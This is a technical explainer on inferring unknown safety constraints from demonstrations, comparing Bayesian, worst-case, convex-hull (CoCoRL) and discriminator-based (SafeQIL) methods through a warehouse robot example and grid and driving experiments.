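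Sampling also becomes impractical when positions and speeds are continuous. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu and colleagues use a neural network to estimate a distribution over how permissible each state-action pair is. Training rewards the network for explaining the demonstrations and penalises it for departing from a prior, but the penalty applies only at pairs in the training data. In regions without data, an exact Bayesian calculation returns the prior, whereas this network's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues let the user set a confidence level and aim to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. If the constraint is too restrictive to be useful, the user can collect more demonstrations.

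### Threshold, penalty and prior

A threshold, a size penalty and a prior each allow a new constraint only if it raises the log-likelihood by enough, so we can compare them by the minimum gain they require. If N demonstrations all avoid a region, forbidding it raises the log-likelihood by N × −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that a demonstration would enter the region if it were allowed.

Under a size penalty, each added constraint must raise the log-likelihood by a fixed amount. A prior has the same effect if the learner looks for the most probable set of constraints and each region has the same independent probability q of being forbidden. The required increase is then ln((1 − q)/q), which is zero for a prior of 50% and about 4.6 for a prior of 1%, so a 1% prior selects the same constraints as a size penalty of 4.6. The Bayesian learner can also report how sure it is.

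Scobee and Sastry's threshold demands 0.1 *per demonstration*, so the total grows with the sample. It acts like a prior that becomes more sceptical as data come in:

| Demonstrations | Gain that a threshold of 0.1 demands | Prior with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 1 | 27% |
| 46 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |

The threshold is thus most lenient when the sample is smallest, which is when false prohibitions are most likely. With large samples, it can be so strict that it rejects rules the evidence supports. With the short aisle closed, a learner that gives a rule against the long aisle a 1% prior would consider the rule more likely than not after 254 trips that avoid that aisle. The threshold would leave the long aisle open after any number of such trips.

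A threshold per demonstration has the advantage of preventing a small error in the nominal model from adding up over a large sample. The 254 trips count as evidence of a rule only if a free driver would take the long aisle 1.8% of the time. If the rewards are slightly off and the true figure is 0.1%, 254 trips without a visit are unremarkable, but the Bayesian learner still concludes that there is a rule. A fixed prior seems better when the sample is small and the model is trusted, and the threshold when the sample is large and the model is rough.

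The exact form of a penalty matters too. Liu and colleagues write the objective as the logarithm of the probability mass removed, minus a penalty for each constraint. Taken literally, this formula almost always forbids something. Removing no mass scores minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, so any constraint that removes some mass scores better. Even if the driver had taken the short aisle on every trip, as an unconstrained driver usually would, the formula would still forbid the middle aisle. Using the logarithm of the likelihood avoids this problem.

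### When actions have uncertain results

Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only if every action has a predictable result. Suppose the short aisle has an automatic door that jams on half of trips. A trip is worth −2 if the door opens and −12 if it jams, because the driver has to back out and go round. The average is −7, so a sensible driver would usually choose the middle aisle, which is worth −4.

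The trajectory formula gives the two outcomes weights of e⁻² and e⁻¹², as if the driver could choose between them, which implies that the door opens on 99.995% of trips through the aisle. The entry probability is then 0.879, and three missing visits give a likelihood ratio of 563, the same as if the door always worked. The learner therefore infers a prohibition when the driver was just being reasonably cautious about a faulty door.

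*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the problem to the definition of entropy. Ordinary entropy measures randomness over whole trajectories, so it mixes the randomness of the environment with that of the demonstrator's choices. *Causal entropy* includes only the randomness of each choice, given the state in which the demonstrator makes it. McPherson and colleagues rebuilt the likelihood using causal entropy. An action's weight now depends on its average result, so the short aisle has a weight of e⁻⁷ and an entry probability of 0.047. Three missing visits give a ratio of only 1.15. Their algorithm evaluates every candidate constraint in a single backward pass through the task, so the computation it needs grows with problem size at the same rate as the original method's.

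Constraints also have to be defined differently when actions have uncertain results, because even a careful driver may slide into a forbidden cell on a slippery floor. McPherson and colleagues therefore allow a small chance of entering such a cell at each step, and the learner has to infer how large a chance the demonstrator accepts. Lowering this limit never makes the demonstrations less probable as long as they stay within it, so the learner again chooses the strictest answer, which is the lowest limit that the demonstrations allow. If the riskiest recorded move had a 10% chance of sliding into the cell, the learner concludes that 10% is the most the driver would accept, although the driver may have been willing to risk 20%. The only exception is that the limit can't be so low that it leaves a neighbouring state with no permitted action. In their grid test, the researchers fixed the limit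 at 25% for every constraint, so the test shows little about how well the method estimates it.

Later researchers have relaxed other parts of the method. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* (Stocking, McPherson, Matthew and colleagues, 2022) extends it beyond grids. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) gives up strict prohibition. Its system raises the estimated long-run value of the state-action pairs in the demonstrations and keeps the values of actions in other states lower on average. A state that no demonstrator visited counts as probably unsafe but isn't ruled out, and a system that ends up there can still look for actions that lead back to safety.

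## What can be proved forbidden if the demonstrator is optimal?

A worst-case learner keeps every set of rules that fits the demonstrations and accepts only the conclusions that all of them share. A maximum-likelihood learner instead picks one set, and a Bayesian learner assigns each set a probability. Because the worst-case learner assigns no probabilities, it cannot conclude that a place is forbidden if even one remaining set permits it, however implausible that set is.

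A Boltzmann demonstrator sometimes picks a poor trajectory, so its choices can't prove that anything is forbidden. Chou and colleagues instead assume the demonstrator is optimal. They use costs rather than rewards, so the demonstrator always takes the lowest-cost trajectory that the rules allow. If another trajectory does the same task at a lower cost than the demonstrated one and obeys every known rule, it must break an unknown rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

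In the warehouse, a trip costs 2 by the short aisle, 4 by the middle aisle and 8 by the long aisle. The driver takes the middle aisle, which leaves eight possible sets of rules for the three unvisited places. An optimal driver would have taken the short aisle if it were permitted, so the four sets that permit it are ruled out. The remaining four all forbid the short aisle, so it is *proved forbidden*. Two of them forbid the long aisle and two permit it, and the same is true of the sealed room, so both places are *undecided*. The middle aisle is *proved permitted* because the driver used it. More trips down the same aisle would add no information.

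### From cheaper trajectories to forbidden cells

The warehouse has only one cheaper route, but a car or a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. The method of Chou and colleagues therefore uses a large sample of cheaper trajectories and divides the space into cells:

1. For each demonstration, define the set of trajectories that have the same start and goal, respect the machine's laws of motion and control limits, and cost less.
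2. Draw samples from this set by *hit-and-run*. Starting from the demonstration, the program picks a random direction in which to alter the trajectory, moves a random distance that way without leaving the set, and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the set.
3. Give each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. These variables must add up to 0 over the cells of each demonstration, and to at least 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory.
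4. Take each unvisited cell in turn, set its variable to 0, and ask a solver whether any choice of the other variables still meets all the conditions. If none does, the cell is proved forbidden.

The conditions in step 3 form an *integer program*, a problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. The set of all its solutions is the *version space*, the machine-learning term for the hypotheses that fit the data. Step 4 finds what the solutions have in common without listing them. A grid of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible forbidden sets, but step 4 runs the solver at most 100 times. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, report that a laptop took about 11.5 minutes to sample 300,000 lower-cost trajectories around a U-shaped obstacle and three minutes to recover the constraint.

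A reverse test, which sets a cell's variable to 1, would prove the cell permitted if no solution remained. On a grid, this never succeeds for an unvisited cell, because forbidding one more unvisited cell can't violate any condition, so the learner can prove a cell permitted only if a demonstrator has entered it. For the same reason, the version space always contains the trivial solution from maximum likelihood, which forbids everything that nobody did.

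Researchers still rely on the premise behind step 1. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns language into robot control, simulates random control inputs and treats those with a lower cost than the demonstration as violations.

### Which state broke the rule?

A trajectory with a lower cost than the optimal demonstration must break a rule, but the learner can't tell where from the cost alone. Suppose the trajectory has seven states and the learner knows that the start and the goal are permitted. The trajectory then excludes only the sets of rules that permit all five states in between, which is one set in 32. If four of the five also appear in demonstrations, the fifth must be forbidden, and the trajectory excludes half of all the sets.

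Chou and colleagues therefore alter one short segment of a demonstration at a time and keep the rest fixed. If only one state changes and the trajectory does better on the demonstrator's objective, the new state must be forbidden. The program can sample a segment by itself only if improving the segment also improves the whole trajectory, which is true when the objective is to minimize a quantity that adds up step by step, such as time or distance.

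Suppose a strip of floor five squares long and one square wide separates two parallel corridors that join at one end. A driver who moves one square at a time starts at the far end of one corridor, goes around the strip, and stops at the opposite point in the other corridor. Crossing the strip at any of its five squares would have been shorter. Each of these shortcuts uses only one square that the driver didn't visit, so the trip proves that all five squares are forbidden. If the strip is three squares wide, each shortcut crosses three unvisited squares, and a rule against any one of them could explain why the driver didn't take it, so the trip doesn't prove that any particular square is forbidden.

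### Four demonstrations on a five-by-five grid

Chou and colleagues used the 25-cell grid mentioned earlier to test how much trajectories shorter than the demonstrated ones help narrow down the possible forbidden sets. Travellers could move in eight directions and took the shortest path that avoided a U-shaped forbidden area. The grid was small enough for the researchers to list every shorter trajectory and count the forbidden sets that remained possible.

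| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations alone | Sets that also explain why nobody took a cheaper route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations entered 17 cells, so those cells are proved permitted. Of the other eight, six are forbidden in all three remaining sets, so they are proved forbidden. The last two are undecided, but at least one of them must be forbidden, because one set forbids only the first, another forbids only the second, and the third forbids both.

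Both cells are in fact forbidden, so no demonstrator will enter either. The learner could still prove one cell forbidden if a demonstrator passed up a shortcut that crossed it but not the other. According to Chou and colleagues, no choice of start and goal on this grid offers such a shortcut, so more demonstrations of shortest paths would not rule out any of the three sets.

### Only the edge can be proved forbidden

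Chou and colleagues prove a general limit on what their cell-by-cell method can learn, even from unlimited demonstrations. Let A be the true forbidden set and Δx the farthest that the machine can move in one time step. Let sd(x, A) be the signed distance from a state x to the edge of A, which is negative for states inside A. Then

states that can be proved forbidden ⊆ {x in A : −Δx ≤ sd(x, A) ≤ 0}

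Every state that the learner can prove forbidden lies within Δx of a permitted state, where Δx is the farthest the machine can move in one time step. A trajectory with a lower cost than the demonstration shows only that at least one of its states is forbidden. To prove that a particular state is forbidden, the learner must know that every other state on the trajectory is permitted. The states just before and just after it are then permitted, and the machine moves at most Δx between each of them and the forbidden state.

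For example, suppose a forklift moves one metre per time step and the site has a circular forbidden zone ten metres across. At best, the learner can prove that the outer metre is forbidden. The inner circle, eight metres across, makes up 64% of the area and stays undecided. If the forklift moves half a metre per step, the undecided part grows to 81%. In continuous time, there is no shortest step, and only the boundary can be proved forbidden.

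The middle of the zone stays undecided even though nobody ever goes there. The driver can't reach it without crossing the outer ring, so a rule against the ring alone is enough to explain why every route through the zone is closed, and it fits all the data as well as a rule against the whole circle. Once the ring is forbidden, the middle is as unreachable as the sealed room, so a probabilistic learner that is certain about the ring also gets a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for the middle.

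The learner often can't prove even the whole shell forbidden. If drivers minimise distance, a straight stretch of road has no shorter alternative, so a driver who goes straight past a forbidden zone reveals nothing about the ground beside the road. The learner can infer more if the drivers' objective also penalises potholes. Suppose swerving through the square beside a pothole would be better under that objective than driving over it. If an optimal driver goes over the pothole, the learner can prove that square forbidden. But if only one sequence of controls gets the machine from the start to the goal in the time available, the learner has no better trajectory to sample and can't prove anything forbidden.

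The test with the U-shaped obstacle showed these limits. After 11 demonstrations, the cells proved forbidden covered much less than the whole obstacle. When the researchers had the solver choose the smoothest set in the version space, in which neighbouring cells tend to have the same status, it recovered the obstacle without error. This worked because smoothness was a correct guess about the obstacle's shape, and Chou and colleagues state that the smoothed version has no guarantee. A learner that knows in advance that the obstacle consists of boxes can also fill in their interiors.

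### When a proof is wrong

The proofs hold only under conditions that a real machine may not meet. On a grid, no cell may contain both permitted and forbidden ground. The program must also check continuous movements often enough to detect every cell that a trajectory enters. Otherwise, a trajectory might cut through a corner of an obstacle between two checks and then cross a permitted cell that no demonstrator has visited. The program would miss the obstacle and wrongly mark the permitted cell as forbidden.

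This happened in a test with a simulated car, where the method marked some permitted cells near the obstacle as proved forbidden. Chou and colleagues could still guarantee that every such cell lay within 8.2 units of forbidden ground, but the map was only about eight units wide, so the guarantee excluded almost nothing. The actual errors were much smaller, and they tended to disappear as more demonstrations entered those cells.

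Wrongly assuming that the demonstrator is optimal can be a more serious mistake. People rarely find the lowest-cost route, so Chou and colleagues also allow for a demonstrator whose cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost of any permitted trajectory. If a demonstration has cost c, every permitted trajectory then has a cost of at least c/(1 + δ). Any trajectory with a lower cost than that must break a rule, but the learner can't be sure about those with costs between c/(1 + δ) and c.

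In the warehouse, the proof that the short aisle is closed requires 2 < 4/(1 + δ), so δ must be less than 1. If the driver might take routes that cost twice as much as necessary, trips down the middle aisle can't show whether the short aisle is closed, however many there are. When the detour is smaller, the proof fails at a smaller δ. If the short aisle cost 3.7 instead of 2, the proof would already fail at a δ of 0.1.

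Chou and colleagues tried this on people steering a car around a box and between some trees in a driving simulator. They assumed that any trajectory with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost was certainly unsafe, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.11. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0, so a trajectory with 95% of the demonstration's cost was unsafe with probability 50%.

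The integer program can't use such probabilities, so the researchers let each cell's variable take any value between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the cell is to be forbidden. The values along a trajectory that is unsafe with probability p must add up to at least p. Many maps meet these conditions, and the solver returned a smooth one. The error was the highest of their grid experiments. They had expected this because some trajectories would get the wrong label.

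A learner that assumes too small a δ may wrongly conclude that permitted states are forbidden. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) had a person move a robot arm in virtual reality and again used the 90% cutoff. After four demonstrations, the method marked some permitted rotations of the arm's gripper as forbidden. Chou and colleagues attribute the error partly to not knowing how far the person was from optimal and partly to dividing the movement into time steps. Adding a fifth demonstration, with rotations close to the limits of the permitted range, removed most of the error.

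Sometimes the data contradict the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. If the driver takes the middle aisle on three trips and the short aisle on a fourth, the short aisle has to be both forbidden and permitted, so the program has no solution. Chou and colleagues resolve such conflicts by keeping every demonstration and dropping as few of the lower-cost trajectories as possible. The short aisle then counts as permitted, whereas a probabilistic learner that allows for occasional rule-breaking would still treat the four trips as evidence of a rule against it.

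The premise also fails for someone who has improved a familiar route in small ways but never considered a different one. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) therefore assumes only that no small permitted change would improve the demonstration. This assumption suits human demonstrators better, but less can be proved from it. Under it, the three warehouse trips would prove nothing about the short aisle, because switching aisles is not a small change.

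### Proof compared with probability

The table sets the worst-case verdicts on the three warehouse trips beside the Bayesian probabilities from the previous section.

| Place | Worst-case verdict | Remaining rule sets that forbid it | Bayesian, starting from 50% | Bayesian, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | Proved forbidden | 4 of 4 | 99.8% | 85% |
| Long aisle | Undecided | 2 of 4 | 51.4% | 1.05% |
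| Sealed room | Undecided | 2 of 4 | 50% | 1% |

A pure maximum-likelihood learner classifies both the short and long aisles as forbidden, while Scobee and Sastry's threshold leaves the long aisle permitted. Of these methods, only the worst-case learner classifies the long aisle as undetermined.

The worst-case verdicts are the limit of the Bayesian ones as the Boltzmann demonstrator's care, β, grows without bound. The probability of entering the short aisle then approaches 1, and that of entering the long aisle approaches 0. The likelihood ratio therefore approaches infinity for the short aisle, which corresponds to "proved forbidden", and 1 for the long aisle, which corresponds to "undecided". The worst-case learner is certain because it assumes a perfect demonstrator. After a single trip, it treats the short aisle as proved forbidden, while a Bayesian learner with β = 1 raises its probability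 that the aisle is forbidden from 1% to only 8%.

The worst-case and probabilistic conclusions differ most when the forgone saving is tiny. If a trip through the short aisle cost 3.99 instead of 2, an optimal driver would still prefer it to the middle aisle, so the worst-case learner would again conclude that it is forbidden. For a Boltzmann driver with β = 1, the two aisles are almost equally attractive, and three trips down the middle one give a likelihood ratio of only about 8. An error of 0.02 in the estimated cost could reverse which aisle appears to cost less and remove the proof, but it would barely change the probabilistic conclusion.

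Ties have the opposite effect. Suppose a warehouse has ten equally good aisles and the driver makes 100 independent trips without ever using the tenth. Those trips are about 38,000 times as likely if the tenth aisle is forbidden as if it is allowed. The worst-case learner still classes the aisle as undecided, because a trip through it would have been no better than the trips the driver made. "Undecided" can therefore describe a place with strong evidence against it as well as one with no evidence, like the sealed room.

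Counting how many of the remaining sets forbid each place can recover some of this information. Chou and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for excessive caution, and credit the idea to *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020). On the five-by-five grid, each undecided cell is forbidden in two of the three sets, so its probability of being forbidden is 67% if the sets are equally likely. But the count wouldn't help with the ten aisles. Half of the remaining sets forbid the tenth aisle whether there has been one trip or 100, because the count ignores how probable each set makes the demonstrations.

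## Should an undecided region be treated as unsafe or as safe?

Suppose the robot has to fetch a box from the warehouse's long aisle, a job the driver never did during the demonstrations. A worst-case learner classes the aisle as undecided, and a Bayesian learner gives a probability that it is forbidden. The robot must either enter or stay out, and neither result is enough to decide which.

The *default-unsafe* convention treats every undecided region as forbidden, and the *default-safe* convention treats every undecided region as permitted. Both merge the question of how probable it is that a region is forbidden with the question of how to act given that probability. The demonstrations help to estimate the probability, but how to act also depends on what the robot stands to gain and lose.

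### A rule for closing a region

Let q be the probability that a region is forbidden. Let L be the loss from entering the region if it is forbidden, and B the benefit that the robot gives up by avoiding it if it is permitted. The expected loss is qL for entering and (1 − q)B for staying out. The robot should therefore stay out if qL is greater than (1 − q)B, which is the same as

q > B / (B + L)

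Suppose the site manager has confirmed that the short aisle is closed, and the learner gives the long aisle a 10% chance of being forbidden before it sees any trips. Three trips down the middle aisle have a likelihood ratio of 1.056, which raises the probability to 10.5%. The decision then depends on the stakes:

| Loss L | Close the aisle if q exceeds | Decision at q = 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
| B/99 | 99% | Leave open |
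| 2B | 33% | Leave open |
| 9B | 10% | Close |
| 99B | 1% | Close |

The trips hardly affect the decision. Without them, the robot should close the aisle if L is more than 9 times B. With them, the threshold falls to 8.5 times B.

Each convention is a limiting case of this rule. As L grows relative to B, the threshold falls towards zero and the robot closes every region that has any chance of being forbidden, which is the default-unsafe convention. As B grows relative to L, the threshold rises towards 100% and the robot closes only regions that are certainly forbidden, which is the default-safe convention.

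An extreme prior can produce the same behaviour as extreme stakes. If a map marks the long aisle as closed, we can't tell whether the learner assigned a high probability to a rule or a large penalty to breaking it. The difference matters when the stakes change. If the box in the long aisle turns out to be a first-aid kit and someone is hurt, B rises sharply, and the robot can recalculate whether to enter only if it stored the 10.5% probability rather than just the label "forbidden".

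The choice of convention makes little difference on trips to the packing table, because the robot has no reason to use the long aisle. It changes the robot's behaviour only when the robot gets a new task, such as fetching the box.

Default-safe also needs a more careful definition than default-unsafe. On Chou and colleagues' five-by-five grid, treating both undecided cells as safe would contradict the demonstrations, so a default-safe learner has to choose a smallest set of prohibitions that still explains the behaviour. There are two such sets, and each omits a cell that is actually forbidden. A default-unsafe learner avoids the problem by treating both cells as unsafe.

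### From regions to routes

The rule should apply to a whole route when it crosses several undecided regions. Suppose a route crosses ten cells, each with an independent 1% chance of being forbidden, and L is 20 times B. The threshold is 4.8%, so each cell looks acceptable by itself. But the chance that at least one is forbidden is 9.6%, so the robot should not take the route.

Some planners work with probabilities for whole routes. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) describes a planner that keeps to routes that satisfy the unknown constraint with a specified probability, and computes that probability exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* describes a planner that also uses a probability distribution over possible constraints. According to that paper,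 sampling many possible constraints and enforcing all of them at once is more cautious but can leave the robot with no route.

A fixed limit on the probability of a violation does not depend on B. A planner that accepts any risk below 5% will take a 4% risk to save one second but not a 6% risk to deliver the first-aid kit. The confidence level in Subramanian and colleagues' method has the same limitation. Raising it moves the learner towards default-unsafe, but users have to work out the right level for the task themselves.

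### CoCoRL: permitting only mixtures of what experts did

The clearest default-unsafe method is CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning). *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces it for demonstrators with different goals, such as drivers heading for different destinations. The learner doesn't know the demonstrators' rewards and needs only safe demonstrations and a list of *features*, the measurable quantities on which the rules might depend.

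CoCoRL describes each demonstrator's policy (a way of choosing actions) by its expected features, which are the average totals of each feature that the policy accumulates, with later steps counting for less. The method assumes that each unknown rule limits a weighted sum of these totals. Such a rule can allow an event as long as it is rare, or ban it strictly if the limit is zero.

Suppose the warehouse has unknown limits on the average time that a driver spends at a pedestrian crossing and in a cold store. Driver A spends 10 minutes per shift at the crossing and 40 in the cold store. Driver B spends 30 and 20. A robot that follows A's routine on half of its shifts and B's on the other half averages 20 and 30. This mixture must be safe. If a rule sets a limit ξ, and the robot follows A for a share λ of its shifts, then

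cost of mixture = λ × (cost of A) + (1 − λ) × (cost of B) ≤ λξ + (1 − λ)ξ = ξ

The argument works for any number of demonstrators and rules. The set of safe policies is *convex*, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. CoCoRL therefore permits only the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. It then uses ordinary constrained reinforcement learning to find the policy in the hull that earns the most reward on the new task.

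This safety guarantee doesn't require the demonstrators to be optimal. Maximum-likelihood and worst-case learners need the reward to infer why a demonstrator stayed away from a place, whereas CoCoRL treats all behaviour outside the hull as unsafe, regardless of why it wasn't demonstrated.

The hull can exclude behaviour that looks safer than anything in the demonstrations. A robot that spent 10 minutes at the crossing and 20 in the cold store would match the lower of the two drivers' figures in both places, but its times would not be a mixture of A's and B's. Both drivers spend 50 minutes in the two places combined, so they could be following a rule that requires at least 50 minutes of inspections there, which the robot would break by spending only 30.

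Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe. For any set of demonstrations, there are limits that permit the hull and nothing outside it. Every demonstrator obeys those limits, so the data can't rule them out. If they are the real limits, a learner that permits any policy outside the hull is wrong.

If the demonstrators are optimal, the learner can also prove that some policies are forbidden. Suppose each driver's reward is a weighted sum of the two times, and B strictly prefers B's own routine to A's. Moving from A's routine to B's adds 20 minutes at the crossing and removes 20 in the cold store. Another change half that size in the same direction would give 40 minutes at the crossing and 10 in the cold store, which B would like even better. B would have chosen that policy if the rules allowed it, so it must be forbidden.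 The robot's policy of 10 minutes at the crossing and 20 in the cold store remains undecided. CoCoRL avoids both policies, although only the first is provably forbidden.

### When does the lost reward disappear?

The price of this caution is the difference between the best reward that the true rules allow and the best reward available in the hull. Lindner and colleagues prove that the expected difference shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate, under three conditions:

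1. The new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones.
2. The rewards are weighted sums of the features.
3. Each demonstrator is optimal for the reward that they have.

The true safe set has flat sides and a finite number of corners. For a reward of this kind, at least one corner is always among the best permitted policies. Once a demonstrator has shown a corner, the learner loses nothing on any task for which that corner is best. Corners that demonstrators rarely show are also rarely needed for new tasks.

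For a safe set with ten corners, the formula gives 459 demonstrations as enough for a 90% chance of losing nothing on a new task. A tighter calculation from the same proof lowers this to 37. But the number of corners can grow quickly as researchers add features, and the number of demonstrations required grows with it.

Lindner and colleagues extend the result to Boltzmann demonstrators, but the formula is little practical help there. With ten corners, four features, β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 (each step counts for 90% as much as the one before), it gives a figure of about 10¹⁸ demonstrations for the same 90% chance. The method may need far fewer in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

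Also, the safety guarantee is exact only if the learner has each policy's true expected features. If it estimates them from a few recorded trips, it may underestimate how often a driver takes a risk, or overestimate it and permit too much. With enough recordings of each policy, any violation of a limit is very likely to stay within a small chosen amount.

### Grid and driving tests

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells, 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times, and four constraints. They repeated each test 100 times with different random settings. CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, and as it received more demonstrations, its reward approached the highest that the constraints allowed. They also tested three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which express the constraints as changes to the reward. None of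 these methods learned safe policies, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

In a further test, moves on the grid always worked, whereas one in five had been random during the demonstrations. CoCoRL stayed safe because its limits apply to the results of a policy, and it recalculated those results for the new grid. A learner that copied the best demonstrated policy became unsafe because the same policy now led to different places.

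The second test used a simulated four-way road junction. Its rules limited collisions to 5% of time steps, leaving the road to 10%, and speeding and driving too close to 20% each. A policy counted as safe if it stayed within these limits, even if it sometimes caused a collision. CoCoRL's policies were safe in all the settings tested, and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. Sometimes the program couldn't find a policy inside the hull, so the car stood still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

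The policies from inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes, because crashes also reduced the reward. They tended to break rules that limited the reward, such as the speed limit.

### Does CoCoRL only replay the experts?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but object that it makes the learner "simply replay previous expert behavior", so it might do very badly on a new task. In the warehouse, suppose the features record visits to each aisle and no driver ever enters the long one. Every mixture of the drivers' trips then has zero visits to that aisle, so the robot will never fetch the box, however many trips it watches.

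The convergence theorem is a partial reply. If new tasks resemble the demonstrated ones, some expert will eventually demonstrate a best policy for each of them, so replaying experts loses no performance. The theorem doesn't cover the box, because no driver in the demonstrations had a reason to fetch it. Kim and colleagues' own guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, and it ensures safety only on average over those tasks.

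Whether CoCoRL can do more than replay demonstrations depends on the features. On the grids, the features were how often the agent took each action in each cell, so a permitted policy had to reproduce a mixture of the experts' frequencies. Lindner and colleagues found that copying the best expert gave exactly the same results as CoCoRL as long as the grid's dynamics stayed the same, even with new goals.

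At the road junction, CoCoRL learned to drive straight on, although all the demonstrators had turned left or right. This worked because the researchers had restricted the features to four kinds of unwanted event: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. A policy of driving straight can have the same rates of these events as a mixture of left and right turns. If the features had also recorded the direction of travel, every demonstration would have had a zero for driving straight, and the hull would have excluded it. By choosing these features, the researchers had therefore assumed that direction didn't matter for safety. Lindner and colleagues say that their method also works with the full list of features but then needs more varied demonstrations.

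### Default-safe: forbidding only what explains the behaviour

A default-safe learner starts with no prohibitions and adds one only when it needs to explain the expert's behavior. In Liu and colleagues' grid example, the learner plans the best route under its current constraints and compares it with the expert's. If the two differ, it marks as forbidden the part of its own route that the expert avoided, then plans again. It stops when the routes match.

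In the warehouse, the learner first plans a trip through the short aisle. The driver didn't go that way, so the learner marks the short aisle as forbidden. Its next plan uses the middle aisle, as the driver did, so it stops adding constraints and the long aisle remains allowed. Scobee and Sastry's greedy search behaves similarly, since it stops when another constraint would do too little to explain the demonstrations.

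The main argument for treating an undecided region as safe is that most unvisited places are permitted, and most go unvisited for reasons other than a prohibition. A robot that can enter them can take on new tasks. A false prohibition is also hard to correct, because a robot that never enters a place gets no evidence that it was wrong to avoid it.

A recent example is the method of Zhang and colleagues, which generates detours by randomly changing the controls over a short stretch of a demonstration. It compares the reward of each detour with that of the demonstration, including an estimate of the reward still to come, and treats the detour as a violation if it would have earned more. The method gets no examples of violations far from the demonstrations, or from detours that would have earned less.

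The table compares the system on four simulated mazes with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from extra data that could include violations. It shows the share of time steps a robot spent in forbidden areas when it planned with each learned constraint. The last column is for a robot that planned with the true constraint but sometimes cut corners.

| Maze | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues | True constraint |
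|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

The new method at least came closer to the true constraint. Its maps of the forbidden areas were also more accurate. The overlap between the predicted and true areas averaged 71% of their combined area, compared with 43% for ICSDICE. The researchers marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method, so the result shows that the new method can locate forbidden areas but not that it can estimate their total size.

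Even this method can forbid too much, because a tempting detour shows only that at least one of its states is forbidden, while training raises the average score of all of them. Zhang and colleagues justify this by reporting that a large share of those states really were forbidden in their tests.

### Dangers that nobody had a reason to approach

A default-safe learner can miss a danger that the demonstrator never had a reason to go near. Suppose the floor at the far end of the long aisle can't bear the weight of a loaded truck. The driver knows this, but would avoid the aisle anyway because it is the slowest route to the packing table. A default-safe learner leaves the aisle open, and the robot falls through the floor when it goes to fetch the box.

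More trips to the packing table are unlikely to reveal the problem with the long aisle soon, because even a driver who knew of no danger there would rarely use it. The usual rate of prohibitions may not be a good guide to places that demonstrators had no reason to visit. People who design a workplace try to keep hazards away from busy routes, so these places may be more dangerous than the rest of the floor.

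If the chance of a prohibition is 10.5% and L is 99 times B, entering the aisle has an expected loss of 10.4B, while staying out has an expected loss of 0.9B. A robot that treats undecided regions as safe enters anyway. If L is only twice B, the expected losses are 0.2B for entering and 0.9B for staying out, so a robot that treats undecided regions as unsafe makes a mistake by staying out. Neither default suits both cases, and a robot that can ask someone before it enters may not need either.

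### SafeQIL: putting a price on unfamiliar states

SafeQIL tries to avoid both too much caution and too much risk. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, which presents the method, objects to scoring a whole trajectory by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe. If ten steps each score 90%, the trajectory scores only 35%, so the learner becomes very cautious. On the other hand, a large reward can lead the learner to take a step that scores only 50%.

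SafeQIL scores individual states instead. A *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to tell the demonstrators' states from the ones that the learner visits, gives each state a number φ between 0 and 1. The closer φ is to 1, the more the state looks like part of a demonstration. In simplified form, the learner's reward for a step is

φ × (task reward) + (1 − φ) × ln φ

The logarithm is negative, so it acts as a penalty. If the task reward is 1, a step from a state with φ = 0.9 is worth 0.89. With φ = 0.5 it is worth 0.15, and with φ = 0.1 it is worth −1.97.

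This has the same form as the decision rule. The probability that the state is forbidden is 1 − φ, the loss is −ln φ, and the benefit is the task reward. A large enough reward can therefore justify entering an unfamiliar state. If φ = 0.1, the reward would have to be at least about 21. A robot that has strayed into unfamiliar states can also find its way back, because an action that leads towards familiar states is worth more than one that leads further from them.

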